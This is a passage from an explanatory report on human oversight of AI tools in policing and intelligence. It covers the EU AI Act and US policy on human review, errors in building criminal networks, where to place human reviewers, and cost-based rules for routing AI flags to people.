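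The objection holds for every verdict that depends on accuracy. A service that restricted software to summaries in 2024 because the software made too many mistakes should have tested it again since. Services should record the reason for each verdict, with a date. If the reason is "people do this better", the service should repeat the comparison whenever it changes its model, and hand the task to the software if the software now does better. A task could also move from manual to assisted if its output became easier to check, and The Cipher Brief's proposed log might make that possible for assessments.

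Some reasons for keeping a task with people, such as the need for someone to answer for the result, remain even if the model improves. If intelligence is delegation, as Martin describes it, an analyst who passes part of the work to software delegates it again, usually without the decision-maker seeing. The analyst therefore has to be able to explain what the software produced. A person under arrest is in a weaker position than the decision-maker, because they never agreed to the delegation and may have no way to challenge the result except through the analyst's explanation.

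Keeping a decision manual for this reason can reduce accuracy. If officers wrongly arrest 20 people in 1,000 cases and relying on software would have led to 10 wrongful arrests, reserving the decision for officers means ten more innocent people are arrested. A service ought to know that number before it defends the policy. Accountability also doesn't always require a person to decide each case, because the head of a service can answer for a threshold, an error rate and a budget. That seems enough for ranking accounts, where a mistake usually wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but it is not enough for an arrest. Suspects can't do much with the fact that the system is right 99% of the time, and need to know why the police think it is right about them.

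### What the law reserves for a person

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many police uses, such as profiling people in criminal investigations. Its *Article 14* (European Commission) requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much.

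Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it (*Article 14 human oversight*). EU or national lawmakers can lift this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and agencies in these areas are the most likely to use such a system. Under Recital 73 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of the two people may be the system's operator. The Act does not expressly require anyone to hide the first person's verdict from the second, so the second check may add as little as Sam's did when he made the same mistakes as Rosa. The rule covers only the biometric match, so it does not require a second reviewer when a network program labels Dina a broker.

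These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set them to start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* confirms that these uses include biometrics, law enforcement and border management. Systems already in use before that date need to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that starts using a tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design therefore has almost three years longer to comply than one that starts in January 2028.

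Article 2 of the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government agency or a contractor runs them. Article 14 therefore does not apply to an intelligence service's own network tool. If the service shares the tool with police for ordinary criminal cases, the tool is no longer used exclusively for exempt purposes, and the Act can apply to the police use.

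The EU's 2016 directive on passenger name records lets national units screen airline bookings for people connected with terrorism or serious crime. Staff must individually review every automated match "by non-automated means" before passing it on, and authorities may not base a decision that seriously affects someone on automated processing alone. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive but read it narrowly. It ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention, partly because it might be impossible to explain why they had produced a match. It also held that states must give reviewers clear criteria and that authorities must prefer the reviewer's result to the machine's. That last rule goes further than requiring human review because it settles who prevails in a disagreement, but a reviewer who always agrees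 with the machine still satisfies it.

American policy puts responsibility higher up. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a memorandum signed on 5 June and known as NSPM-11, tells agencies to adopt AI faster and makes commanders, directors and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for keeping its use within the law. It criticises America's competitors for using AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight", but no clause requires a person to review an AI system's output. The closest is a requirement that systems be controllable, which a human on the loop would satisfy because the memorandum defines it as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed.

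NSPM-11 also rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject, NSM-25, and its associated guidance. It ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems by 3 September, along with a classified annex and an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The governance policy is supposed to follow the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate", so it could restore a duty of human review. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported in June that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority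 over lethal force. The provision concerns the use of force, but an analyst can put someone under suspicion long before that.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks many rules requiring human oversight do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that these rules assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests they mostly can't. In a passage quoted by Wilson and colleagues, he writes that the rules then "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". Because a human will check the results, an agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to reject, and can blame that person when the tool fails.

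Wilson and colleagues call the broader habit "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, and point out that it can bring a legal advantage. Some protections in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation apply only to decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an organisation may escape them by adding a person who changes nothing. The Court of Justice later narrowed this gap, ruling in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Police work comes under a separate EU directive, but the same reasoning could apply when an officer nearly always follows a risk score.

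One reply to Green is that legislators can require evidence that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight is effective. A checklist would answer almost none of Green's objection, because it can confirm that Rosa has a stop button and a training certificate but not whether she ever rejects a false flag. An experiment could show whether she removes 900 false positives or none. Green similarly would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting it. A secret service can't hold a public review of its targeting software, but it could give the same evidence to an inspector or a parliamentary committee with security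 clearance.

Defenders of human review can also argue that, even where it doesn't improve accuracy, it gives the affected person somebody to question. That argument holds only if the reviewer has the power to reject the AI's output. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports the view that oversight depends on the overseer having enough knowledge of AI, training and authority. A junior analyst who must clear 500 flags a day and explain every rejection to a supervisor has little of that authority. If one of those flags leads to a wrongful arrest, the official who set the quota should answer for it too.

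## Checking a network while it is being built

Software can propose which records belong to the same person and which people have ties, and an analyst then approves or corrects the proposals. The analyst usually decides before anyone has computed any network measures, so each approval looks minor, but one wrong approval can determine who appears to hold the network together.

### A false merge

Suppose police have records on two separate groups of four. Hana, Igor, Jo and Tom Reed all know one another, and so do Lea, Mona, Nils and Tom Reid. Nobody needs a go-between within their own group, and no path links the two groups, so all eight people have a betweenness of 0. Then a program matches Reed and Reid as one man whose name was misspelled, and an analyst approves the merge.

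```
Hana \           / Lea
Igor --   Tom   -- Mona
Jo   /           \ Nils

(Hana, Igor and Jo still all know one another,
 and so do Lea, Mona and Nils.)
```

The three people on the left and the three on the right form 9 pairs, and the only path between the two people in each pair runs through Tom. His betweenness is 9, the same as Dina's in the network of car thieves, and everyone else's is still 0, so the police's network now includes a broker who does not exist.

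The analyst cannot tell from the map alone whether Tom is one person or two people merged by mistake. His contacts fall into two sets with no other tie between them, which is a reason to check the merge, but a real broker's contacts would look the same. She has to return to the original records and look for a contradiction, such as two dates of birth, or two phones in use in different cities at the same time. She should see the records side by side, because a merged profile pools the addresses and phone numbers without showing which record each came from.

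Failing to merge two records of the same person causes the opposite error, as when Dina's second phone hid her role. Berlusconi (2012), in *Do all the pieces matter*, notes that people in organised crime often use different phones for different contacts, and that the registered holder of a phone may not be its user. A rule that treats each phone or each subscriber as one person will therefore cause both kinds of error.

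Even a very accurate program will make false merges in a large database. There are nearly 50 million possible pairs among 10,000 records, so a program that wrongly joins one pair in a million makes about 50 false merges. Record-matching programs commonly use two cut-offs. They merge pairs that score above the upper cut-off, leave pairs below the lower one separate, and send the rest to a clerk. Suppose 1,000 pairs go to the clerk, 300 of them real matches, and she has Rosa's error rates from the earlier example. She confirms 270 real matches and 70 false ones, so her review adds more false merges than the 50 the program made.

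She would do better with evidence that the program did not use. If it compared names and birth dates, showing her the same details is likely to make her repeat its guess. A photograph or a travel record might settle the matter. On social media, there can be very little evidence to start with. Casoria and Romano (2026) report in *Social-HUMINT* that Sherlock, a tool that looks for one username across many platforms, produces many false positives. Even when it correctly finds an account, the account may belong to a stranger who picked the same username.

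### Where the file ends

The choice of boundary can change who ranks first, as the example starting from Ana showed. The analyst often inherits the boundary from a police file, which may stop at a national border, when the budget runs out, or at the people a prosecutor expects to convict. *Using social network analysis to study crime* (Bright, Brewer and Morselli, 2021) reviewed 72 published works that built networks from criminal justice records. Seventeen acknowledged problems with the boundary and 46 acknowledged missing data. The review also cites research on the 2005 London bombings in which analysing a single cell gave entirely different results from analysing the larger network around it.

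A boundary set this way leaves people at the edge of the network with one tie each, because nobody collected their other contacts. The analyst should ask why collection stopped at each of them. It is reasonable to stop because a person was not involved, but not because he lives in another police force's area. A second data source can show how much is missing. *Assessing the missing data problem in criminal network analysis* added DNA traces from unidentified offenders to police data on known offenders, which made the networks larger.

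The period a network covers also affects who appears central. Catlin, Berlusconi and Lloyd (2025), in *The Game is the Game*, studied Operation Cicala, a 612-day Italian investigation of cocaine and hashish traffickers that recorded 128 people and 280 ties. Of the ten people with the most ties over the whole period, only six were consistently central. One became prominent only after police arrested a leading trafficker in mid-2009. The other three were less involved by the end, but an analyst who treated the overall ranking as current would still have placed them near the top. Computing the measures separately for every few months would reveal these changes.

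### What counts as a tie

Bright and colleagues found that studies defined "co-offending" differently. Some counted people arrested together, some counted people who took part in the same crime, and others counted people who faced the same charge. The team should write down its rule for what counts as a tie before anyone extracts one, and a reviewer should test the rule on awkward cases. One common rule ties together everybody who attended the same event. Shvydun (2025), in *Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data*, warns that this gives people who connect two events a disproportionately high betweenness. A waiter who worked at two weddings, each with nine guests, would lie on all 81 shortest paths between one set of guests and the other.

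Language models can apply a rule to thousands of reports, but they do some tasks better than others. In *LLMs for qualitative and mixed-methods social network analysis*, Boudourides (2026) separates finding the names in a text from interpreting the relationship between them. Models are adept at finding names, but how well they interpret relationships varies with the model and with how explicit the text is. For example, "Carl collected an envelope from Dina" could describe a payment, an errand or a birthday card. Boudourides would keep interpretation with the researcher on methodological grounds, even if models came to do it as well as people. That is reasonable for a scholar, but an investigator also needs to know how often the model is wrong.

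Casoria and Romano tested a simpler task, using language models to build profiles of volunteers from their public social media data. The extracted facts reached an F1 score of 97.3%, far above older rule-based methods. F1 is an average of precision and the share of real facts that the system finds, and is high only when both are high. A tie between two people is harder to extract than a fact about one person, because both identities and the relationship must be right. If a model gets each of the three right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, 91% of its ties will be correct. In a network with 280 ties, like Cicala's, about 24 would be wrong, not counting any ties the model missed.

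A service can measure the model's error rate on its own reports. Two analysts separately list the ties in 100 reports and then settle their disagreements. If they agree on 400 ties and the model returns 420, of which 360 are on the agreed list, the model has missed 40 ties and returned 60 that are not on the list.

```
Precision:            360 / 420 = 86%
Share of ties found:  360 / 400 = 90%
```

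The service should also score the analysts' first lists against the agreed ties. If one analyst found only 88% of them, the model's 90% is no reason to go back to manual work. The service should also check whose ties the model missed. Forty omissions scattered across the network may do little harm, but if they all involve one man who uses three aliases, he could drop out of the ranking. In daily use, a reviewer can look for omissions by reading a few reports in full before seeing the model's list.

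### Ties that software infers

Some programs add ties that no record contains. *Using social network analysis to combat organized crime* treats the search for missing links as one of two main operational uses of network analysis, alongside finding influential members. One common method, the Adamic-Adar index, assumes that people with contacts in common probably know each other. It gives more weight to a shared contact who has few ties:

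```
score(i, j) = sum, over each contact k that i and j share,
              of 1 / log(number of ties k has)
```

In the network of seven, Carl and Eva have no recorded tie, but both know Dina. Because Dina has only two ties, the pair's score is 1/log 2, or 1.44 with natural logarithms, the highest of any unconnected pair. If the program adds this tie as its best guess, Carl and Eva no longer need Dina to connect them, so her betweenness drops from 9 to 0 and the detectives' main finding is lost.

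The method can also miss hidden ties. Ana and Finn score 0 because they share no contacts, but they may be talking on phones the detectives don't know about. Secret links between two groups often join people who share no contacts, so the program is most likely to miss the ties that matter most to an investigator looking for brokers.

An inferred tie can be a good reason to request another phone record. It should look different from a recorded tie, as it does when drawn with a dotted line on an Anacapa chart, and the analyst should compute every measure with and without inferred ties. Software should not use one inferred tie to infer another.

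### How far errors move a ranking

Researchers usually study how data errors affect centrality rankings by introducing errors into a network and comparing the new ranking with the old one. Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006), in *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data*, deleted and added nodes and ties in random networks of various sizes and densities. Accuracy fell smoothly as errors increased, and the different centrality measures responded similarly. That would be reassuring, since an analyst who knew the error rate could put a margin of error around each score.

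Shvydun tested 16 measures on 113 networks, including terrorist and criminal ones, and made 1,000 altered versions of each network for every kind of damage. When 30% of the ties were missing, the ranking by degree still had a correlation of at least 0.78 with the original, so roughly 89% of pairs of people kept their order. Most measures related to betweenness were among the most sensitive, because losing one tie can reroute many shortest paths. About 44% of the networks connected film characters and most had fewer than 100 nodes, so the exact figures may not carry over to a police database. The contrast between degree and betweenness seems more reliable, since Lucchese also found it in six networks of companies and board members after introducing 15 kinds of fault, such as misspelled names and companies that did not exist.

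According to *Effects of missing data in social networks*, Sparrow thought betweenness was probably the most useful measure for criminal networks. An analyst can use it to find possible brokers, but a narrow lead in betweenness is much less reliable than a narrow lead in degree.

Missing people generally harm an analysis more than wrong ties do. In *Garbage in Garbage out*, Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025) tested the effect of both errors on four networks: a London youth gang, a 'Ndrangheta group, a New York cocaine ring and the Madrid train bombers. They hid a random share of the people, ranked the rest, and calculated how quickly the true network would fall apart if police removed the highest-ranked people in turn. Hiding 20% of the people severely weakened the leading ranking methods. One wrong tie per person made very little difference, and errors in ties became serious only when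 they affected a large share of the people.

Yeung and colleagues scattered their errors at random and averaged the results, so their finding is compatible with the false merge of Reed and Reid. A merge moves all of one person's ties to another at once, and when it joins two separate groups, it gives the merged person the highest score in the network. An average error rate is therefore little help in judging whether the person at the top of a particular list belongs there.

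Catlin and colleagues tested a different kind of error on Cicala by adding ties that the police might have missed. They ranked people by Katz centrality, which counts a person's direct and indirect connections and gives less weight to longer chains. The ranking for the whole period stayed fairly stable until they had altered about 20% of the network. They added no new people, so their test leaves out the error that did the most harm in Yeung and colleagues' study.

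Faults in a network change its communities less than its rankings. Lucchese's faults barely changed the communities, and after the false merge a program would still find the two groups, with Tom in one or the other. A community map that looks right is therefore weak evidence that the broker is real. The analyst should run the community program several times with different random starting points and mark anyone who changes groups between runs, as Dina would.

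### People who are already under surveillance

The studies that remove people or ties at random also understate a problem in police data, where the gaps depend on whom investigators watch. Suppose ten people all call one another. Each has nine ties and a betweenness of 0. If police tap the phone of only one of them, Vera, they record her nine ties and none of the others.

| | Vera's ties | Each other person's ties | Vera's betweenness |
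|---|---|---|---|
| True network | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Police tap Vera | 9 | 1 | 36 |
| Police tap Vera and Will | 9 | 2 (Will has 9) | 14 (Will also has 14) |

With one tap, Vera appears to connect all 36 pairs of the other nine people. If the police respond by watching her more closely, they will record still more of her contacts and her lead over the others will grow. Sparrow suspected that some people looked central in the hand-drawn charts because the police had more information about them, and Bright and colleagues describe the same effect in modern research.

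Documents written later in a case show even less of the network. Berlusconi examined Operation Oversize, an Italian investigation of a 'Ndrangheta group. The investigation's wiretap records contain 933 conversations. Police transcribe the calls they consider relevant, the arrest warrant contains a selection of those, and the judgment usually contains fewer still. People who were not charged tend to drop out along the way, so a network built from a judgment partly reflects the prosecutor's case.

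To check for this, the analyst can ignore the tap on a person's own phone and count only the calls that other people's taps recorded. Without her own tap, Vera has one tie, from Will's phone, the same as each of the eight people nobody tapped, so her apparent importance came entirely from the surveillance. The map should also mark who was under surveillance, so that nobody compares Vera's nine ties with another person's one as if the police had watched both equally closely.

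People who were not under surveillance may instead have scores that are too low. In Cicala, police had 65% of the people under surveillance, and when Catlin and colleagues followed the rankings over time, those of the other 35% were less certain. *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025) takes a more formal approach. It uses statistical models to represent how data come to be missing and tries different assumptions on six covert networks. An analyst can then state an assumption such as "we miss most calls between untapped phones" and see how it affects the results.

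### Accounts that behave alike

Platform investigators often have no record of who knows whom. To find accounts under common control, they look for accounts that do the same thing at nearly the same time, such as posting the same link or text. A program scores every pair of accounts for similarity, draws a tie between any two that score above a threshold, and reports the resulting communities as possible coordinated groups.

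The threshold can create groups out of coincidence. Suppose 1,000 unconnected people share a popular news story at random moments over ten hours. If the program ties together any two who posted within a minute of each other, it will draw about 1,660 ties. Chains of these ties form roughly 150 groups that contain nearly all the accounts, although nobody coordinated anything. Requiring the same coincidence on more stories removes most of the false ties:

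| Stories that both accounts must share within a minute | False ties expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,660 |
| 2 | 5 or 6 |
| 3 | Almost none |

The calculation assumes that people post independently, but they often don't. If 200 supporters of a football club receive the same goal alert, they may post the same clip within a minute every Saturday, and a threshold of three or even ten stories would not separate them from coordinated accounts. A higher threshold also misses operators who add random delays.

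A human reviewer can check whether an alert, a fan club or a trade union would explain the pattern. She should also look for evidence the program did not use, such as whether the accounts share a device or payment card, or were opened on the same afternoon. Chains of accounts need particular care because one false tie can attach an innocent account to a real group. She should check what links each account to the rest and clear those that depend on a single match. She also has to judge whether the coordination is deceptive, since volunteers in an election campaign may openly agree to post the same message at noon.

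Earlier detection tools mostly judged accounts one at a time. Botometer, from Indiana University, scored how automated a Twitter account looked, and researchers often called every account above a chosen score a bot. Base rates made this risky. If one account in 20 is a bot, a tool that catches 80% of the bots but also flags 5% of the people will flag more people than bots. Such a score also can't reveal an operation that pays people to post by hand. Comparing accounts with one another can, but the base-rate problem is larger because 100,000 accounts make about 5 billion pairs.

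### What to check first

Nobody can recheck every merge and tie in a large network, but software can work out which ones the conclusion depends on. It undoes each merge and removes each tie in turn, recomputes the measures, and records whether the leading names change. For the seven people in the car-theft case, the results are:

| Tie removed | Dina | Carl | Eva | Highest betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
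| None | 9 | 8 | 8 | Dina |
| Carl–Dina | 0 | 0 | 2 | Eva |
| Dina–Eva | 0 | 2 | 0 | Carl |
| Ana–Ben | 9 | 9 | 8 | Dina and Carl |
| Finn–Gus | 9 | 8 | 9 | Dina and Eva |
| Any one of the other four | 9 | 8 | 8 | Dina |

The detectives should first verify Dina's own two ties by confirming that she was using the phone and that the calls meet the rule of five a month. They should check Ana–Ben and Finn–Gus next, and the other four ties can wait. When several items would change the conclusion equally, the analyst should start with the most doubtful, such as a merge based only on similar names. *Influence of measurement errors on networks* (Martin and Niemeyer, 2019) addresses the related problem of estimating how robust a measure is in a network that already contains errors.

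Testing one item at a time can miss errors that support each other. Suppose the program had also wrongly merged Jo with Nils. Tom and the merged Jo–Nils would then share the paths between the groups, with a betweenness of 2 each. Correcting only the Jo–Nils merge would raise Tom's score to 9 and make the remaining error look more convincing. The analyst should therefore repeat the test after each correction. The last step is to compute the measures from verified merges and ties alone. If the broker no longer appears in that run, the finding depends on a merge or tie that nobody has checked.

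Missing ties need a separate test, in which the software adds each absent tie in turn. In the car-theft case, the phone records show no tie for 13 of the 21 possible pairs. Nine of those 13 ties would connect the two trios directly, and adding any one of the nine would move Dina out of first place. The detectives can't verify calls they have never seen, but they can find out which phones their records don't cover. Their assessment should also state that Dina ranks first only if the two trios have no direct contact.

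## Placing the reviewer and choosing which cases to send

A reviewer's usefulness depends on when she sees a case and which cases reach her. Much of the best evidence comes from breast screening, because hospitals eventually learn who had cancer. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) used data from a Scottish screening service to compare 17 ways of using a single AI tool, most of them by simulation. One arrangement would have cut the reading work by 44% but missed a cancer that the usual two readers found. Another would have cut the work by up to 31% and found 10.4% more cancers. The two arrangements used different thresholds and gave people different cases to read.

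### Five placements

Suppose a person needs 10 minutes to judge a case from scratch, 1 minute to compare her answer with the tool's, and 5 minutes to check the tool's answer without first judging the case herself. One case in ten needs a third opinion, which takes 20 minutes. If the tool settles the clear cases itself, it refers one in five to a person, and an auditor reads one in twenty.

| Placement | Errors it can catch | Errors it cannot catch | Hours per 1,000 cases |
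|---|---|---|---|
| The person judges first, then sees the tool's answer | Errors that only one of them makes | Errors both make, and wrong first answers that the person won't give up | 183 |
| The tool answers first and the person checks | Errors that show in the evidence the person looks at | Wrong answers that look plausible, and anything the tool left out | 83 |
| Both judge independently and a third party settles disagreements | Errors that only one of them makes, if the third party decides correctly | Errors both make | 200 |
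| The tool settles clear cases and refers the rest | Errors among the low-confidence cases | Errors the tool makes with high confidence | 33 |
| The person audits a sample | Errors in the sample, and faults common enough to appear in it | Individual errors outside the sample | 8 |

Reviewers are less influenced by an AI's answer, good or bad, if they judge the case first. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) recommends the same step for accountants, but leaves open whether recording a first estimate prevents over-reliance or makes people stick to their own mistakes.

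This placement is also hard to arrange when the tool chooses the cases. If Rosa receives only flagged accounts, she knows the tool's answer before she opens the file. To hide that answer, the service would have to mix in unflagged accounts, and adding one for every flagged account would double her reading.

Software can instead recheck cases that people have already cleared. In the Scottish study, the tool flagged 1,345 of the 10,889 women after the normal readings had cleared them. Readers looked at those mammograms again, called back 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that the normal process had found. Most of these extra looks took under 30 seconds. A second look can also use a better test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial among women whose mammograms were clear but whom an AI rated as high-risk. The rate of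 "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had an MRI scan. An MRI can show tumours that a mammogram doesn't, so the closest equivalent for Rosa would be checking a new source of records rather than rereading the same file.

When the tool answers first, reviewing is faster but less independent. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike two faces were. A label showing an earlier decision shifted their ratings, and it made no difference whether they believed a computer or a person had made that decision. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists were more sceptical of AI. Their odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from an AI as when it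 came from a colleague. But final decisions were less accurate after an AI's first reading (80.8%) than after a radiologist's (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the readers could remove.

Independent judgements make disagreements visible, but the result then depends on whoever settles them. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second of two human readers with an AI in the records of 50,000 British women, and had pairs of readers settle the disputed cases. These arbitrators removed many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on 93 women who did have cancer, 80 of whom the original screening had missed. The AI had flagged about a third of the cancers that doctors found only later, and fewer than a tenth were still flagged after arbitration. The arbitrators sometimes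 had good reason to doubt the AI, which had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the tumour's position was on record. First and second readings fell by 50% but arbitrations rose by 53%, so a service that adopts this arrangement needs to plan for more arbitration.

Auditing takes the least reviewer time of any placement and corrects the fewest individual cases. It mainly estimates the error rate. If an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 errors in a million accounts. Auditing works well alongside a tool that settles clear cases, because nobody would otherwise review them.

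### A routing rule

A service that lets the tool settle some cases needs a rule for which ones to refer. Let p be the probability that a flag is real. The rule requires p to be calibrated, which means that of all the flags the tool scores at 0.3, about 30% are real. Suppose that acting on a false flag costs 100, dropping a real one costs 400, and a review costs 15. The reviewer, like Rosa, makes the wrong decision on 10% of real flags and 10% of false ones. The expected costs are:

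```
Act without review:    100 × (1 − p)
Drop without review:   400 × p
Review:                15 + (0.1 × 400 × p) + (0.1 × 100 × (1 − p))
                     = 25 + 30p
```

Review has a lower expected loss than dropping the flag when 25 + 30p is less than 400p, so p must be above 25/370, or about 7%. It has a lower expected loss than acting at once when 25 + 30p is less than 100 − 100p, so p must be below 75/130, or about 58%. The service should send flags with p between those limits to a person, drop those below and act on those above.

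| p | Act | Drop | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 20 | 26.5 | Drop |
| 8% | 92 | 32 | 27.4 | Review |
| 20% | 80 | 80 | 31 | Review |
| 50% | 50 | 200 | 40 | Review |
| 90% | 10 | 360 | 52 | Act |

At 90%, review costs more than acting mainly because the reviewer would wrongly clear one real case in ten.

In the search of a million accounts, 90 of the 1,090 flags were real. If the tool gives no individual scores, p is about 8% for every flag, which is only just high enough to justify review. Having Rosa read them all costs 29,950 in her time and mistakes, compared with 36,000 for dropping them all and 100,000 for acting on them all. If scores separated the stronger flags from the weaker ones, the service could skip some of that reading.

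The limits depend heavily on the weights the service gives to different outcomes. If acting means an arrest, and the service gives a false arrest a weight of 1,000 instead of 100, the range for review becomes 25% to 94%. The lower limit rises because the reviewer's own false positives also carry more weight. The service should record the weights it chooses.

### What breaks the rule

If the tool's scores are poorly calibrated, the wrong cases go to review. Suppose it scores a group of flags at 60% when only 30% are real. Under the rule, the service acts on them without review, at a true expected cost of 70 per flag, when a review would have cost 34. The service can correct the scores by comparing past scores with outcomes, provided it learns the outcomes, but this doesn't help if the scores are unrelated to the truth. A tool that gives all 1,090 flags a score of 8% can be perfectly calibrated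 and still not help the service choose which ones to review.

Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this problem. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 750 audits of patient records and sent the least confident answers to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach the target of 76% combined accuracy, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, probably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. Chatrath and colleagues chose the policy that needed the least human review on one set of cases, then confirmed it on another. A service should set and check its own review thresholds the same way.

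Reviewers may do worse on the cases they receive than in general. If Rosa's error rate on uncertain flags is 30% instead of 10%, a review costs 45 + 90p, and the range of p for which review is worthwhile shrinks to about 15% to 29%. At an error rate of 41%, no flag is worth sending to her.

If there are too few staff to read every flag within the limits, the service should give priority to those where a review saves the most. With the original costs, a review saves 49 at a p of 20%, 23 at 40%, and 10 at 50%. Referring the cases closest to 50%, where the tool is least certain, is right only when the two mistakes cost the same, though many systems do it. The service can also get the same result by raising the cost assigned to a review until the number of referrals matches what staff can handle. At a cost of 40 instead of 15, the range narrows to between about 14% and 38%.

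The law may also require a person to review every decision against someone, as the EU's rules on airline passenger records do for automated matches. Every flag above 7% then goes to a reviewer, with no upper limit. For a flag that is 95% likely to be real, review raises the expected loss from 5 to 53.5, of which 38 comes from real cases the reviewer wrongly clears. She can reduce that part of the loss by confirming such flags unless she finds strong evidence against them. She will then approve almost all of them, so the service should make sure she still has time to look for that evidence.

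### Learning to defer

The routing rule is based on the assumption that the reviewer has the same error rate on every case. Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods that drop this assumption. These methods train a program on past cases that include the tool's answer, the reviewer's answer and the correct one. The program learns to estimate whether the tool or the reviewer is more likely to be right on a new case. It refers a case to the reviewer only if her expected errors, plus the cost of her time, come to less than the tool's expected errors.

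Suppose two flags each have a 20% chance of being real, so a rule based only on the tool's confidence would treat them alike. Without review, either would cost 80. One account posts in a language Rosa knows well. She errs on 5% of such cases, so her review costs 15 + 8 = 23. The other posts in a language she reads badly, where she errs on 45% of cases and her review costs 15 + 72 = 87. The program should send her the first account and give the second to a colleague who knows the language, or leave it to the tool if nobody does.

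Collecting the training data takes a lot of Rosa's time because she has to judge many cases with known answers, including cases the program won't send her later. The data also go out of date. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, point out that standard versions of the method treat people's ability as fixed. In their study, individual raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. A program trained on first-round data would have referred too few cases to them by the last round.

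### Spending a fixed checking budget

Sometimes a service has a fixed number of checks to spend and doesn't yet know which of its AI's tasks are unreliable. For example, it may use a language model to extract ties from phone transcripts, police reports and social media posts, and have time to check 600 of them. If it knew how hard each task was, it could use a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934:

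```
Checks for a task are proportional to √(w × A / c)
```

Here w is the task's importance, c is the cost of a check, and A is the variation in people's answers that the AI's predictions can't explain. In the simplest case, where the checks only measure how often the AI is wrong, A is e × (1 − e), where e is its error rate. If the AI is wrong on 2% of ties from transcripts, 10% from police reports and 30% from posts, and the three tasks have equal importance and checking costs, about 94 of the 600 checks go to transcripts, 200 to police reports and 306 to posts.

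*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) offers a method for when A is unknown. After each check, a program updates its estimate of A for that task and an upper limit on how large A could plausibly be. It then uses the upper limits to assign the next check to the task where one more would reduce the total error most for its cost. A task with few checks has a high upper limit, so the program keeps returning to it until the data show that it is easy.

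On simulated tasks, the method was as accurate as spreading the checks evenly and used up to 22.7% fewer of them. On a real survey with 68 questions, it saved at most 4.5%. The gain is larger when tasks differ more. When Ye and colleagues varied the tasks' importance, cost and difficulty, the error was up to 40% lower than with even spreading.

The method suits the auditing placement because it estimates averages, such as the share of wrong ties in each kind of report, but it doesn't identify which ties are wrong. It also assumes that the checked cases are a random sample of the ones that matter and that people's answers are correct. If Rosa and the model both misread the same slang, the program will rate the posts as easy and stop sending them for review.

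### Two tests of routing by confidence

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested routing on fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written in reply to users and asked an AI fact-checker whether each was accurate. The fact-checker searched the web and answered each question 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable answers that agreed with the most common one. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The majority vote of about five people recruited online, who could also search the web, was right on 80.6%.

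The researchers then used the human vote for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Using the human vote raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%, or 91.3% when people were given the AI's search results and selected quotations. Jain and colleagues picked the 0.62 threshold because it did well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on a new set. They also found an improvement across a range of thresholds below 0.74.

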